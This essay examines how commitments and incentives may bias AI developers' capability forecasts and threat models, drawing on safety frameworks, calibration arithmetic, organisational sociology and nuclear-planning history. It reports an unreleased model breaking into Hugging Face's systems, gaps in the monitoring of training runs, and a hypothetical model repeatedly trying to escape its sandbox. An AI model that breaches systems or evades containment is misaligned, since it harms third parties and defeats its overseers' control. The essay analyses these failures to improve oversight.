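# Organisational commitments and bias in AI developers' capability forecasts and threat models

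## What developers forecast, what they guard against, and what counts as bias

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, predict what those systems will be able to do and decide which dangers to prepare for. Governments, customers and investors act on these judgements. The companies have also staked money and reputation on particular answers. People worried long before AI that such commitments would bias how an organisation judges new evidence. It may overlook a danger that would upset its strategy, or predict a capability because its plans depend on it. Some commitments instead give it reason to exaggerate a danger. But it is easy to blame bias too often, because forecasts fail for many reasons and a company with an interest in an answer can still be right.

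A *capability forecast* is a statement of what a technology will be able to do by a given date or at a given scale. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. That is an estimate of a trend, and it becomes a forecast when someone extrapolates it.

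A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and which safeguards would stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's scenarios, which cover state and non-state actors and separate high-skill attackers from low-skill ones. The reviewers scored the developer's risk modelling at 41% and asked it to publish the causal steps leading to each harm.

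An *organisational commitment* is a strategy, investment, public promise or belief that an organisation would find hard to give up. A *doctrine* is its settled view of how its technology works, what it is for and what matters in using it. A doctrine is often also a commitment. For example, if a laboratory believes that larger models will keep getting better and has told its investors so, that doctrine becomes hard to drop.

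### From forecast to safeguard

Developers act on forecasts and threat models through a *safety framework*, a published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Karnofsky (2024) describes the logic, which he helped to develop, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until protections Y are in place. Companies call X a *capability threshold*.

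Cyberattack is a useful example because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step. (OpenAI was rewriting the document by August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).) OpenAI's staff begin with the threat model, looking for a causal path from an AI capability to "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. They track a capability closely only if the path is plausible, they can measure the capability, the harm is severe, the danger is new compared with that posed by the tools of 2021, and the damage is immediate or beyond repair. In the 2025 version, cyber capability met these criteria but persuasion did not.

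OpenAI uses forecasts to decide what to test and when. It tests a model partway through development if its "forecasts and threat models" suggest a severe risk before release, and it promises extra protection for models that it forecasts will reach the top threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also includes "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" as a step in risk assessment in its template for developers subject to the EU's Code of Practice.

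OpenAI then runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it has fixed in advance as signs that a model may be dangerous. Human experts can follow up with slower investigations. An internal Safety Advisory Group compares the results with two capability thresholds and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. A model is at "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI must protect a High model against misuse before releasing it, and must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

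In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It tightened isolation and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls.

Now suppose the forecast at the start is wrong. A developer's models can manage one-hour cyber tasks, and its planners believe serious danger begins at four hours, which is two doublings away. If each doubling takes eight months, they have sixteen months. But in February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body behind the eight-month figure, cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which would leave a little over nine months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that two later models substantially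 exceeded both trends. The revised figure also depends on the test settings. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as specifying 80% reliability and a cap on how much text a model may process.

A team working to the sixteen-month schedule watches for short attacks and builds short tests. It learns little about the four-hour threshold from good scores on those tests, so nobody orders the safeguards that the threshold requires, and the security staff who would have built them will not be hired until next year. The protection will arrive more than half a year late even if everyone after the planners does the job properly. Karnofsky counts this kind of road-mapping among the benefits of if-then commitments, but it is a benefit only if the dates are about right.

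A mistaken threat model can do damage even when a developer's forecast dates are right. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the High threshold for cyber requires "automating", whereas AI might massively strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The wording leaves some room, since OpenAI offers automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. Amazon's threshold, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces, is based on *uplift*, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than without it. Two companies could run their own tests on the same model and reach different verdicts because they had pictured different attackers. Harms that nobody has pictured are a worse problem. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those already observed,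 those imagined but not yet seen, and those unimagined. Analysts cannot assign probabilities to the unimagined ones, and that group will stay large if people infer future risks only from past ones.

OpenAI has described a case in which an early judgement about risk limited a later safeguard. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". It had not monitored other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI then widened the monitoring, which took up roughly 20% of the monitored computing. It did not say in that post whether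 the break-in came from an unmonitored run, so it is unclear whether a better ranking of risks would have prevented the breach. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing, the practice of sealing a model off from other systems, as its only means of containment.

One good reply is that an if-then rule should work even when the forecast fails, because, as Karnofsky points out, people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers can also leave a margin by acting when tests show that a threshold is near. But this reply holds only for capabilities that someone has named and is testing for.

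### Which way the commitments push

The pressures described here are hypotheses about incentives, and showing that any of them has influenced a judgement requires other kinds of evidence.

Several leading developers have bet on *scaling*, the expectation that present methods will keep producing more capable systems when given more data and computing power. A company that has bought the computers has reason to forecast large gains soon. The same bet could also lead it to underestimate capabilities, because it may be slow to notice what an outsider can do with an older model and clever software. Investors strengthen the incentive to forecast large gains. Optimistic forecasts draw funding and talent, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked.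 They also note that researchers at the laboratories have an incentive to emphasise how much AI contributes to their work. Danger is a more awkward subject for investors, because it threatens delay, but a frightening capability is also impressive. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety, though no court had ruled on that when ITPro covered the suit in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

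An organisation's mission can bias it towards expecting rapid AI progress or towards expecting disaster. OpenAI says it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. That mission makes little sense to someone who thinks AGI is a century off, so OpenAI has a reason to expect it sooner. Organisations that exist to prevent an AI catastrophe, including independent safety groups, have a corresponding reason to think one is likely, because their case to donors and regulators weakens if the danger shrinks.

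Published promises make some findings more burdensome for a developer. If a Critical rating requires a halt, the people who interpret the test scores have a reason to rate the model High instead. After a public failure, though, missing a danger may harm the company more than a false alarm would, which creates pressure to choose Critical. OpenAI's announcement about Astra went against its commercial interest in shipping the model, and the company has since written that its new requirements slow its releases. Anyone who claims that developers always bend their findings towards release has to explain this. The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards, under conditions, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, which gives OpenAI some reason to rate a rival's model as dangerous.

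A developer's release policy can also bias its view of misuse. Karnofsky explains that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that publishes weights therefore has a reason to think misuse is unlikely or minor, while one that sells access through its own servers has a reason to think that open release is reckless and that its own monitoring is sufficient.

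These pressures do not determine what a person will believe. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They also treat investment as evidence in itself, since investors lose money when they are wrong.

### Measuring an error in one direction

Here, *bias* means an average error in one direction over many judgements, so a single miss does not establish it. AISI, which sells no models, underestimated the pace of progress in cyber capability in November 2025. If a developer had published the same eight-month figure, critics would have been quick to attribute the error to the developer's wish to look safe.

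Deliberate misstatement is a separate problem. A company that tells investors to expect a capability in 2027 while its internal plans assume 2032 is hiding an accurate enough forecast, and comparing its public and private documents would expose the gap. *Self-selection*, the tendency of people to join organisations built on beliefs they already hold, can tilt an organisation's forecasts even if no one in it has distorted the evidence. Detecting it requires finding out what employees believed before they joined. The distinction matters for remedies, because stricter review of test results will do little for an organisation that has hired only people who already shared its beliefs.

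Forecasting error can be measured only if forecasters give probabilities for events that clearly happen or fail to happen. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% occur, and likewise for other probabilities. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, gives each forecast a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If a forecaster gives 90% to a model passing a certain hacking test this year, and it passes, her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If she gives 70% to its passing a harder test, and it fails, her penalty is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Her average penalty is 0.25, the same as if she had given 50% to both.

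The Brier score squares the errors, so it measures their size but not their direction. Bias is better measured by the average of p − o. Here the errors are −0.1 and +0.7, which average +0.3, an overestimate of capability, although two forecasts are far too few to support a conclusion. The questions must also all be framed the same way ("will the model succeed?"), or two overestimates of capability could have opposite signs and cancel out.

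Someone can be free of bias in this sense and still forecast badly. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten events, of which six happen, and 10% to ten others, of which four happen. Her probabilities average 50% and half the events occurred, so her average error is zero. Yet she is badly overconfident, and her Brier score of 0.33 is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving every event 50%.

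Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, the largest question in the field, cannot yet be scored. Sarma and colleagues note that none has come true, and that a good record on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

### Three tests, and a trap for the judge

Testing whether an organisation's forecasting errors follow its interest requires a series of forecasts with known outcomes and a statement of that interest written before the outcomes were known. Without that advance statement, the test is worthless for AI developers, because they have so many conflicting commitments that a critic can find a motive for any mistake.

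Organisations with different interests may read the same evidence differently. For example, a company that publishes weights and a company that sells access might both assess how much a particular model would help an attacker. If publishers of weights repeatedly find less danger, their interest in publishing could explain the difference. Self-selection could also explain it, because engineers who think misuse is a minor problem may prefer to work where they can publish.

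Examining a developer's procedures can help show whether it holds unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group may end its assessment if a model's automated scores stay below the indicative thresholds. A finding that the model has crossed a threshold also depends on wider judgement, including whether the test's method was sound. A company keen to release a model may therefore scrutinise high scores more closely because they are unwelcome. However, the written rules do not establish bias, since the group can order deeper investigation in either case and OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A log of how often staff rechecked high and low scores would be better evidence. Even then, some asymmetry would be reasonable, because a surprising result deserves more checking than an expected one, regardless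 of whom it suits.

All three tests are open to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was before it happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and they assigned a higher probability to whichever ending he had told them was true. The same mistake is easy to make about the Hugging Face breach. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. This warning was one entry in a long table that also covered engineered pathogens and self-improving AI systems, and a reader could not tell then which entry would matter first. After July 2026 it looks like a prediction that the company ignored. A fair judge has to consider what the evidence available in April 2025 supported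 and count the warnings in the table that have not come true so far.

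## How an organisation's commitments shape what its members believe

To show that a commitment has biased a forecast, a critic needs to explain how the commitment affected the forecasters. Sociologists and organisation theorists have proposed several explanations, few of which require anyone to lie. An organisation hires people for a purpose, makes promises, spends the money those promises raise and then gets unexpected results. Its members' beliefs can go wrong in a different way at each stage.

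### What the staff know how to measure

Eden (2006), who studied nuclear war planning at Stanford, argues in *Response to My Critics* that an organisation's history and goals determine whom it recruits and which problems its recruits work on. She calls the resulting outlook an *organisational frame*. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition, which covers "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", the strategies people use and the limits they place on acceptable solutions.

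An organisation's commitments can shape its members' beliefs over decades. Specialists develop methods for the problems their employer cares about, and these become routines, such as standard calculations and test procedures, that new staff learn when they arrive. A related problem gets no specialists or budget. Eventually the organisation has detailed manuals on the first problem and almost nothing on the second, and its staff sincerely tell anyone who asks that the second is too uncertain to calculate. Eden developed this idea to explain why American war planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out the fire damage.

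Shared understandings also limit what people ask, as the sociologist Erving Goffman argued. Eden illustrates this with a briefing on the US nuclear war plan. Someone in the audience asked how many people the plan would kill. The briefing officer answered that they were discussing "counter-military operations" and went on with his slides.

Eden draws on older theories of organisations. Herbert Simon argued that nobody can attend to everything, so organisations split a large problem into parts and give each department a goal it can manage. Staff then notice what bears on their own part. James March and his colleagues, who studied how organisations learn, saw that success with a mediocre method can keep a team from adopting a better one. The team gets more practice at the method it already uses, and the better method then looks worse because nobody is skilled in using it. The economists Richard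 Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as a firm's memory. A firm remembers how to do something mainly by doing it, so a skill that nobody uses fades even if someone once wrote it down.

Suppose an AI developer hires mostly machine-learning engineers, who build tests that a computer can score. Such tests work well for hacking, because a model either gets into the protected file or doesn't, but poorly for slow manipulation of a user over six months. OpenAI's rule of tracking only what it can measure is sensible, but what a company can measure depends partly on whom it has hired. A company with fifty psychologists might be able to measure manipulation well enough to track it.

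Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) argue that routines can also help an organisation adapt, as well as keep it stable, by connecting people who would otherwise work apart and giving them a shared understanding. Hughes, a historian of technology, prefers the term *organisational momentum*, which includes the capital sunk in buildings and equipment as well as the skills and habits of the staff. This wider idea allows another explanation of the same neglect, which is that the engineers may know their tests miss something but lack the money to build new ones. A manager could test this by offering the money. If the engineers start work on the neglected problem at once, the budget was the obstacle, but if they still insist that nobody can study it, Eden's explanation looks better.

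An organisation's members may be right that nobody can study a problem they have neglected. Eden admits that she had to take a side on the physics, treating fire damage as predictable while people were still arguing about it, and she accepted the risk of being wrong. One of her critics applied the sociologist David Bloor's principle that the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. The physicists who thought they could predict fire damage also had their own training and institutions. So a frame can explain how a group reached its belief, but someone still has to check whether the belief is true. Eden's account would be less convincing if organisations with quite different goals and histories had all neglected the same problem, because the problem itself would then be the more likely cause. She asked about British and Russian practice but didn't get clear answers, and she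 calls comparison with other countries perhaps the most important extension of her research.

### Who chooses to join

Self-selection can shift a firm's forecasts a long way. Suppose researchers' estimates of the years until some AI milestone are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. A firm founded to reach that milestone hires only from the quarter of researchers with the shortest estimates (below about 13 years). Its staff's estimates would then average about 7 years, because the mean of the lowest quarter of a normal distribution is 1.27 standard deviations below the overall mean.

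The staff's estimates also vary less than the field's, with a standard deviation of about 5 years instead of 10. A new employee who finds that all her colleagues expect the milestone soon may take this as confirmation, even though the hiring process would have produced the same agreement whether or not they were right.

Real firms are less selective, because people also take jobs for the pay or the colleagues, and a company that doubles in size every year cannot reject many applicants for their views on the future. If half the staff came from the lowest quarter and the other half from the field at random, their average forecast would be about 14 years. The same arithmetic applies to organisations that exist to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they recruit from people who think one is likely.

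None of this shows who is right. If the milestone arrives in eight years, the firm hired the people who understood the technology best. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, faced the same difficulty when it studied real predictions collected before today's language models. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, it reported that the median researcher working on AGI was around two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. It took this as support for self-selection, but conceded that greater expertise could also explain the gap.

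AI Impacts argues that sorting optimists and pessimists into different groups biases the average prediction only when one group supplies most of the predictions. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, so a reader who averaged published predictions would mostly have been averaging the views of people who had chosen the field.

If recruits arrive with the same estimates as people outside the firm and move towards the firm's view over the next two years, self-selection does not explain why they agree with it. They may have given in to their colleagues, or they may have learned something inside the firm.

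### Who inside is surest

Members of an organisation differ in how firmly they believe in its technology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, suggests that the people closest to a technology do not necessarily trust it most. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explain that the most certain people in his account are those who use the knowledge and have committed themselves to the technology without doing the experiments. The people who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they have watched experiments go wrong. Outsiders and competitors are also uncertain, often for moral or political reasons. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory therefore dips in the middle, which is why MacKenzie calls the pattern a trough.

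In an AI company, the person who ran a test may know that the score fell by ten points when she reworded the instructions. Her manager sees one number on a slide. The head of sales hears that the model "passed" and has planned a launch based on that. People leave out more of the doubts each time they report the result, and those who hear it last have the most reason not to ask about them. People can become more certain that a safeguard works in the same way.

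Brown and Michael tested the theory on xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, clinicians and policymakers, and ran focus groups with members of the public. People closer to the laboratory did tend to be more doubtful. But scientists who were raising money made confident claims about their own work, which the theory does not predict. Brown and Michael's explanation is that these scientists are also entrepreneurs, and as entrepreneurs they are users of their own findings.

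That answer protects the theory, but if every confident scientist counts as an entrepreneur for the occasion, no observation can contradict the trough. To test the theory, researchers would have to assign the roles before measuring confidence, for example by putting the same question anonymously to engineers, managers and customers. If the engineers turned out to be as sure as the managers, MacKenzie's pattern would not hold for that company. The AI Impacts figures also fit the theory poorly, since the researchers closest to AGI were more optimistic than their colleagues in the rest of AI. But optimism is not a clean measure of certainty, because a person can expect AGI early and still be very unsure of the date.

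The trough also changes over time. Brown and Michael's interviewees remembered a time when far more people were confident about animal organs, and the trough had narrowed by the time of the study.

### Promises that bring in money

An organisation's forecasts can change what happens. Harro van Lente, an early contributor to the *sociology of expectations*, wrote in a passage that Brown and Michael quote that a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". He later co-wrote a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, with Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006).

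Suppose a company forecasts that a model with ten times the computing power will be able to run a software project on its own. Investors who believe the forecast pay for the computers. Rival companies make the same investment because they are afraid of falling behind, chipmakers build new factories, and students choose courses that prepare them for the work. The capability may then arrive years earlier than if the company had kept quiet. Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted a steady increase in the number of components on a chip, and the industry later used the prediction as a timetable.

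Once the investors have paid, the company has to deliver what it promised. Staff who began by asking whether the method would work now ask how to make it work by March, and anyone who returns to the first question is holding up the project. A promise to outsiders can therefore affect what people inside the company believe, even if the managers who made it had private doubts.

Forecasts are harder to score when they can affect the outcomes they predict. If a company's prediction comes true because the prediction raised the necessary money, its error is zero, even if the original reasons for it were poor. Conversely, a developer that forecasts a dangerous capability and persuades others to prepare for it may prevent the harm and later look alarmist. The Brier score and the average error both treat the outcome as independent of the forecast.

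Funding cannot make every promised technology work. However confident investors are, a patient's body may reject a transplanted animal organ, and the organ may carry an animal disease. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers set up in 2002 to study the effects of expectations about technology, holds that expectations are decisive for a technology's success, but that early hype often far exceeds what follows. If heavily promoted technologies succeeded no more often than comparable ones that attracted less attention, one could conclude that promises raise money but do little to help a technology succeed.

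People continue to make promises that fail partly because they seldom face the consequences themselves. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs gain from a rising share price straight away, while investors, patients and governments usually suffer from the disappointment later. Not everyone learns from these disappointments. Researchers with first-hand laboratory experience applied the lesson of xenotransplantation to stem cells, the next great hope of the time, but some prospective users thought that stem cells would be different.

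### Putting in more after bad results

In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, Staw (1981) describes how someone who has suffered a setback can often hope to recover the losses by committing more to the same plan. If that also fails, the losses are larger and so is the temptation to try again. The person who chose the plan has a particular reason to continue, because stopping would mean admitting that the first investment was a mistake. *Vicarious entrapment* gives the example of a nuclear power plant that the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build in 1965, at an estimated cost of $70 million. The company spent over $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially.

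Escalation of spending also affects forecasts, because anyone who asks for more money has to explain why the next attempt will succeed. After a disappointing training run, the executive who argued for it may sincerely come to believe that the method only needs a larger run. An executive who had opposed the run would probably find the same results less encouraging.

Persistence can also be sensible. A company that has already spent $900 million on a data centre, and needs another $100 million to finish something worth $300 million, should finish it. The decision depends on future costs and benefits, so the money already lost does not by itself show that continuing is a mistake. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing cases are mostly organisational and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. A developer may keep paying for a doubtful method because it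 fears leaving the field to a rival.

Researchers disagree about how much escalation of commitment comes from people's wish to justify themselves. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, concludes that this wish is at least part of the explanation. Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic evidence that personal responsibility plays a role, but it has not held up especially well. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one attempt with a mixed result and one that failed. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined results from across the literature because few people had systematically compared its many explanations.

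*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested the responsibility hypothesis outside the laboratory, in banks. If bankers protect bad loans because they made them, a new chief executive should judge the same loans more harshly. Ordinary changes of leadership are a poor test of this, because the board may have dismissed the previous executive over those loans. In India, however, government-controlled banks retire their chief executives at a fixed age, whatever the state of the bank. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* found that executives who took over after such retirements set aside more money for future defaults and reduced lending.

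*Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) uses the same retirement rule to study the global financial crisis, when 11 of India's 27 government-controlled banks changed chief executive. The regulator had let banks restructure troubled loans without classing them as bad. According to *Lending in a crisis*, the Indian School of Business's summary of the research, chief executives who had been in office before the crisis used this freedom to restructure bad loans, or lent more to firms already failing. Newly appointed chief executives were more likely to stop lending to insolvent borrowers.

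These findings fit Staw's hypothesis, but ISB attributes the behaviour to concern for reputation. An executive near retirement benefits if the losses appear after he leaves, and he may know that the loans are bad. In Staw's hypothesis, he has persuaded himself that they are good. The accounts would look the same in both cases, so distinguishing misstatement from bias would require the executives' private estimates. The newcomer's harsher view of the loans may also be exaggerated, because she benefits from declaring losses early, while she can still blame her predecessor.

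### Warnings that become ordinary

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a slower process, in which no single decision looks reckless. She introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her history of the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. Engineers see a result outside the range they expected. They investigate, find an explanation, judge the risk acceptable and record that judgement. When a slightly worse result appears, they compare it with the one they have already accepted, so the difference seems small. After several rounds they accept results that would have alarmed them at the start, though they have followed the organisation's procedures throughout.

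An AI developer could do the same. Suppose a model under test tries to reach a computer outside its sandbox. The team finds a wrongly set permission, corrects it and records a configuration error. A month later another model finds a different way out, and the team reports that such attempts are a known problem with the test environment. Both explanations may be true, but the team has begun to treat escape attempts as a property of the test environment and will start its next report from that assumption.

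Vaughan's account differs from one in which managers know that a risk is unacceptable and take it anyway. Memos showing that they knew would support a charge of misconduct and count against normalisation. Records showing that staff had compared every new anomaly with the original standard would also count against normalisation. Her account is vulnerable to hindsight too, because engineers on many successful projects accept anomalies that never cause an accident, and a fair test would have to include those cases.

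A calculation shows how much evidence people can lose in this way. Suppose a danger has a prior probability of 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9. Each warning is six times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and the warnings are independent of one another. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by six each time:

| Warnings received | Odds when the evidence accumulates | Probability | Probability if each warning is judged alone |
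|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6 to 9 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 36 to 9 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 216 to 9 | 96% | 40% |

A team that resets its estimate to the original 10% before considering each warning will never get past 40%. If its rule is to act when a danger is more likely than not, it will never act, however many warnings arrive. The team assesses each warning correctly but errs by starting again each time. Under a rule that required action at 30%, it would have acted at the first warning, so a team can partly protect itself by setting a low threshold for severe harms.

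### When it is rational to discount a warning

Defenders of an organisation can reasonably answer much of this by saying that people should be sceptical of surprising evidence, because surprising results are often wrong. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most other physicists assumed there was a fault, and they are not generally considered biased for trusting a century of evidence over one measurement. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

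The arithmetic supports them. If the prior probability of a danger is one in a thousand, a warning of the same strength as before raises it only to about 0.6%, so engineers who receive that warning and carry on working have reasoned correctly. Three independent warnings raise it to about 18%, so even engineers who see all three can reasonably think the danger is probably not real. The warnings may also be less independent than they look, and if all three come from the same faulty test, they provide no more evidence than one. An organisation that treated every alarm as a discovery would spend its time investigating errors in its own instruments.

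An outsider who sees a developer dismiss a warning therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the developer was biased. But rational discounting has limits, and the first is that it reduces a warning's weight without removing it. Suppose a team doubts its test and decides that each warning only doubles the odds of danger, instead of multiplying them by six. Three independent warnings would still raise the probability from 10% to 47%. A team whose estimate is still 10% after the third warning has given the warnings no weight.

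People can also use the same prior belief twice. An engineer who initially thinks a danger is 10% likely might reason that a test that detects it must be faulty, and so gives her no reason to change her mind. It is fair to suspect a fault, since a surprising result is some evidence of one. But her 10% estimate already accounts for the danger being unlikely, so she cannot also use that to dismiss the result. To dismiss it, she needs separate evidence about the test, such as false alarms on models known to be harmless.

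A researcher should check a welcome surprise as carefully as an unwelcome one. If a model that had failed every safety test suddenly passed one, she should look as hard for a fault in the test as she would after an unexpected failure.

Someone who discounts evidence rationally can say in advance how much of it would change her mind. If her prior is one in a thousand, four independent warnings as strong as the original raise the probability of danger to about 56%, and a fifth raises it to 89%. If an engineer has found no fault in the tests and still puts the danger at one in a thousand after the fifth warning, she can no longer use her prior to defend that figure.

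## Military case studies: nuclear fire, the German rocket and the missile gap

Armed forces write down their reasoning, and governments eventually declassify some of it, so historians can check what planners believed and when. For half a century, American nuclear planners calculated the blast damage a bomb would do to a city but not the fire damage. In 1943, Churchill's chief scientific adviser doubted the existence of a German rocket that had already flown. In 1961, when the Soviet Union had four missile launchers, US agencies' estimates ranged from a few to at least 120.

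### Good predictions of blast and none of fire

A nuclear bomb wrecks buildings with a blast wave, a sudden jump in air pressure followed by violent winds. It also gives off a flash of heat that sets fire to paper, furniture and wood across a wide area almost at once. If enough of these fires merge, they become a *mass fire*, or firestorm, which draws in air at hurricane speed. Burr (2004), editor of the declassified document collection *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, summarises Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, 40 to 65 square miles would be on fire, out to a radius of about 3.5 to 4.5 miles. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings, but it would damage a considerably smaller area than the fire.

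Eden (2003), in *Whole World on Fire*, traces the planners' neglect of fire to the Air Force doctrine of precision bombing. In the 1930s, American air officers came to believe that bombers should destroy particular targets, such as factories vital to an enemy's war effort. High explosive suits that job. An analyst who knows a factory's strength and how near the bomb will land can estimate whether the walls will fall. The Royal Air Force, which bombed at night, attacked whole districts and soon learned the value of incendiaries. American crews also burned Japanese cities in 1945, but the analysts who went on to plan atomic attacks kept estimating blast damage to particular targets.

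After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey documented the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brode (2005), a physicist who studied nuclear blast for decades before turning to fire, writes in his letter *Book Review on Fire* that the surveyors had clearly been told to measure blast. Some of them complained that fire had got in the way. Civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock then helped develop the method for choosing targets, but no comparable fire experts took part. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had a system of Vulnerability Numbers, which rated targets by their resistance to blast. According to Burr, the system predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy.

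Weapons tests widened the gap between what planners knew about blast and what they knew about fire. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could see the effects of blast alone. This was sound experimental practice, because a fire would have destroyed the evidence of blast damage, but planners learned nothing about mass fire from tests run this way. Cunningham (2005), in a review of Eden's book, quotes the MIT physicist Theodore Postol's exasperation that everything had burned down while the researchers worried "about whether a nail came out of a wall or not".

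The government made one significant early attempt to study fire. The researchers failed to distinguish between a fire that spreads from one or two starting points and a mass fire, in which a great many fires start at once. A spreading fire depends heavily on wind and the gaps between buildings. The researchers found no way to predict the damage, and planners concluded that fire was unpredictable.

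### Officials who objected

The planners had plenty of warnings. In July 1952 three analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, expected a five-megaton bomb dropped on a city to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Burr notes that they briefed officials up to and including President Truman on their study. In 1957 John Morse, a naval captain advising the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study of "bonus" effects, the planners' term for damage beyond what they had counted on. The study had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted the total effect. Morse reported that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed every copy.

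The objections reached the top of the government in 1960, when a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, led by the head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, produced the first unified plan for nuclear war. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, worried that counting only blast damage had inflated the number of weapons required. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote to his senior officers that firestorms were certain. Burke, who was not neutral, had opposed the joint staff's creation because he thought the Air Force was using it to take over nuclear planning.

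The joint staff answered in June 1961 with a study of its damage criteria, which concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur". Its analysts pointed to Nagasaki, where they believed no firestorm had followed the bomb. Postol disputes this, arguing that the valley at Nagasaki worked like a fireplace, with its sides as the walls and its upward slope as the flue.

These exchanges make Eden's explanation more precise. People in government had thought of fire, since a defence secretary and an admiral had both complained about it, but the office that did the calculations had no number for fire to use. In 1961 an analyst who agreed with Burke would first have had to invent a method, and everyone on the staff had learned to work with blast.

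### How much the planners left out

Estimates of how much fire would add to the damage from a nuclear weapon varied widely and were far from settled. Eden told an interviewer that, as a very conservative estimate, mass fire would double the damage from a modern weapon. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which she cites, gave much larger figures, with fire damage reaching two to five times as far from the explosion as blast damage. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the burned area would be four to twenty-five times the area that the blast destroyed.

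Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, concludes that planners who counted only blast could demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. If fire doubles the area each weapon destroys, half as many weapons will cover the same city. This reasoning does not apply to buried missile silos, because burning the countryside around a silo does nothing to the missile. The Air Force gave high priority to silos, so the excess of weapons must have been smaller than the figures for area suggest.

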